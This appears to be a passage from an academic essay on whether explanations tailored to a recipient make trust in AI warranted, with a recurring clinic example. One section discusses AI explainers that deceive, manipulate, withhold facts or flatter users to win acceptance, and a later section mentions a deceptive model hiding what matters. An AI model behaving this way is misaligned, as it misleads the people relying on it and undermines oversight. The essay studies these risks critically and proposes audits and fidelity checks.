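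Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, whereas the visual puzzles require people to translate words into shapes. The students could also check an argument about a law-test question against the text in front of them. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations rarely improve joint decisions unless people can use them to verify the answer. The contrast could also be due to differences between the models and in the quality of their explanations.

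If checking is what matters, a recipient model can also help the system choose reasons that the recipient can check, a use the gap claim omits. "Her eGFR is 28" is a good reason to give a doctor partly because the doctor can open the blood test and notice if it belongs to somebody else. The patient cannot do this, but the system could tell her "your record says you take ramipril", and she can object if she stopped taking it last year.

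Everybody in a group received the same kind of explanation, whatever they knew about chemistry or logic. The experiments therefore test whether explanations make trust warranted, but leave untested the proposal that fitting explanations to a person does so.

### What people report about their own trust

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of the kind explainable AI produces, with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, people's ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and of their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Both rose in all seven scenarios, which ranged from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. People with the least experience of such charts benefited most, as one would expect if the text filled gaps in their knowledge.

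But Truss and colleagues did not test what people had understood or compare good predictions with bad ones, so people might have reported the same increase in trust for a much worse model. Some of the increase may also have had little to do with the charts. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to mention improvements in accuracy where available, and the text about circuit boards included the claim that such charts had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. This may be a good reason for trust, but it is based on a track record rather than an understanding of the model.

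Asking people whether their trust is warranted does not establish whether it is. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated one system they had used. The responses are consistent with a chain in which people who find a system explainable also say they understand it, trust it, consider their trust well matched to its performance, and rely on it.

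Two doctors could both report that their trust matches their system's performance, even if one system is right 95% of the time and the other 60%. If they give the same answers, the survey cannot distinguish them. A doctor who trusts her system too much may even be the more certain of the two that her trust is well judged. Rehman acknowledges that the survey cannot establish causes, actual calibration or appropriate reliance.

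Even taken at face value, the chain from explainability to reliance is weak. Multiplying the reported coefficients along it gives 0.349 × 0.388 × 0.631 × 0.600, or about 0.05. Someone who rates a system's explainability one standard deviation higher would rate their reliance only about a twentieth of a standard deviation higher by this route. The route from perceived accuracy gives about 0.19, so people in this survey seem to have based their reliance more on perceived accuracy than on explanations.

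### A good fit to the person and a poor fit to the system

An explanation can suit its recipient well without being faithful to the system's reasoning. Bauer and colleagues assessed eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction against seven criteria for good explanations. All eight studies included tests with people, but none examined the robot's internal reasoning, so it is unknown whether the explanations were faithful to it. In one study, people considered a robot that reasoned about their beliefs more trustworthy. Without a check of the robot's reasoning, the higher ratings are not evidence that this trust was warranted, though the explanations may have been accurate.

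Fidelity matters because a faithful explanation can reveal a fault in the system to the recipient. Suppose the clinic adds a second program that reads each patient's record and writes the best medical case for the warning, tailored to whoever asks. The first program then breaks and issues warnings at random. When it happens to warn about the 74-year-old, the second program still writes that her eGFR is 28. The explanation is as good as before, so the doctor has no reason to trust the system less.

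People do not seem good at noticing when an explanation is separate from the process that produced the answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model wrote after DeepSeek R1 had answered, but for only 56.5% of R1's own written reasoning. Such reasoning is not always faithful either.

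An explanation with low fidelity can still help if it is weak when the advice is wrong. When the broken system warns about a healthy 75-year-old, the second program finds no kidney problem to write about, and the doctor may notice that the argument is weak. Palod and colleagues' experiment found something similar. Participants accepted 36% of the answers when they found R1's reasoning unhelpful and 87% when they found it helpful, but their judgments were correct 67% of the time in the first case and only 56% in the second.

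This protection disappears if the second program can always give a plausible reason. A program that is very good at finding reasons that each doctor would consider sensible could therefore make warranted trust harder to achieve. It would help to let the program report that it found no good reason for a warning.

### Knowing what somebody will not notice

A model of the recipient can also help an explainer mislead. Street (2024) argues in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* that inferring what users know and feel would let language models tailor explanations to them, but also deceive and manipulate them. Street cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to users who appear less able to evaluate those answers. Saha and colleagues' teacher model lowered its student's accuracy to chance by giving explanations that it predicted would mislead the student. An explainer can also mislead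 by leaving something out, which is hard for the recipient to detect.

An AI system can mislead users even if nobody intends it to. A company might reward its system whenever users accept its advice, and the system would learn to use whatever it knows about them to make them accept it. Street also worries about systems that please users in the short term by not contradicting them. The patient, for example, would probably prefer to hear that an occasional ibuprofen is fine.

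An explainer rewarded when the doctors decide correctly may still learn to persuade them, because that can be the easier way to earn the reward. In the clinic example, raising acceptance of all advice from 70% to 90% adds 12 percentage points to the doctors' accuracy. Getting them to catch 60% of errors instead of 30%, with no change in how they treat right advice, adds only 6. Giving equal weight to the share of right advice accepted and the share of wrong advice rejected would remove this incentive, since indiscriminate persuasion would then gain nothing.

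The explainer still needs a model of the recipient, because it uses the same knowledge to correct the patient's belief about supermarket medicines. But there is reason for somebody other than the recipient to look at the explanations. An auditor could compare what the system told different people about the same warning, and check whether any fact it withheld from one of them would have changed that person's decision.

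### Running out of time

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that even an honest, willing explainer may fail. In their model, the explainer has a network of concepts and has to find one that the recipient also knows, then build a path from it to the new idea. Let N_R be the number of concepts the explainer has and N_K the number the recipient shares. If every concept connects to every other, the average number of attempts before the explainer finds a shared one is

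N_R / (N_K + 1).

Suppose the clinic's system has 300 concepts and the patient shares nine of them, so the system needs 30 attempts on average. If the appointment leaves time for only ten, the system will fail nearly three times in four, even though it and the patient have enough in common. With 600 concepts and the same nine shared, the average rises to 60, so greater expertise makes explaining harder. Each failure can also lower the system's estimate of how much they share, which may make it rational to give up.

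Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust an AI system because it cannot explain itself to them in time. But their explainer searches almost blindly, because they assume that each side can find out what the other knows only by trying. A recipient model is supposed to reduce this problem. If the system could rule out two thirds of its concepts without losing any that the patient knows, the average number of attempts would drop from 30 to 10. The result therefore supports modelling the recipient at least as much as it supports giving up on explanation.

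The model also makes explaining look too easy by assuming that the recipient accepts any path from a shared concept to the new idea, however long. A patient who knows what a coffee filter is may still not follow an eight-step explanation that leads from it to ramipril.

When explanation fails, Truong and colleagues recommend that developers build verifiable track records in specific domains. Trust based on such a record is extrinsic in Jacovi and Miller's sense. The patient could follow the system's advice because an independent body tests it every month and publishes the results. The tests would have to involve patients like her and keep up with changes to the software. But she still would not know why the drug is risky, so this trust would not help her advise her sister. Truong and colleagues also regard trust as an inferior substitute for explanation because people cannot apply or adapt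 knowledge they have only taken on trust.

### Conversations in which a model explains itself

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, are more hopeful about what an explainer can do with a model of the recipient. They use *agentic interpretability* to mean a conversation in which a language model builds a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user understand the language model. They contrast this with *inspective* methods, in which researchers examine a model's internal workings from outside. They argue that without a picture of the user, a language model has to guess what the user needs or explain at great length, and users have to keep repeating what they do not know.

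This proposal addresses the gap that matters for the trust claim, which is what the patient doesn't know about the system. She would learn what information the system uses and when it tends to be wrong, as well as what ibuprofen does to her kidneys. The system would need a second-order model to do this, because it has to represent her beliefs about the system itself. It would also offer explanations unprompted, which could help with a false belief that she would never think to ask about.

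The examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program teaches a strong player an unfamiliar concept by setting puzzles slightly harder than those the player can already solve. In another, researchers alter a model's internal workings while they talk with it, much as surgeons talk with awake patients during brain surgery. If the model's account of itself does not match what these changes reveal, the researchers have reason to doubt that account.

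A simpler intervention would work in the clinic. Suppose the system's explanation is that the patient's poor kidney function triggered the warning. An engineer changes her eGFR, a measure of kidney function, from 28 to 90 in a test copy of the record, and the warning stays. The engineer then restores the eGFR and changes her age from 74 to 60, and the warning disappears. The explanation was false, however well it suited the patient. Checks like this address the fidelity objection, but they need someone with access to the system and time to run them.

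Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could use what it knows about the user to hide what matters, and even a cooperative conversation may leave out important behaviour. They consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes safety work. They also expect evaluation to be difficult, because the user's replies are part of the method and no two conversations will be the same. They suggest using language models in place of some users, though these may be more attentive than any patient. Another suggestion is to measure whether people do better at a real task after the conversation.

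Jacovi and Miller's check would be a useful addition. Doctors would talk with the system about its warnings and then decide on new cases. For half of the doctors, the engineer would secretly have lowered the system's accuracy from 80% to 60%. Within each half, some doctors would have conversations based on what they themselves know, and the others would have conversations based on what another doctor knows. If conversations based on their own knowledge lead doctors to accept 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, they should accept 80% of all advice when the system is 80% accurate and 70% when it is 60% accurate. If conversations based on another doctor's knowledge lead them to accept 90% of advice whether it is right or wrong, acceptance should be 90% at both levels of accuracy.

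Testing only whether doctors can predict the system's output would not be enough to show that their trust is warranted. A doctor who has worked out that the system warns everybody over 70 can predict its warnings perfectly, but should trust them less than before. Akula and colleagues nevertheless called a score for this kind of prediction "justified trust" in their study of CX-ToM.
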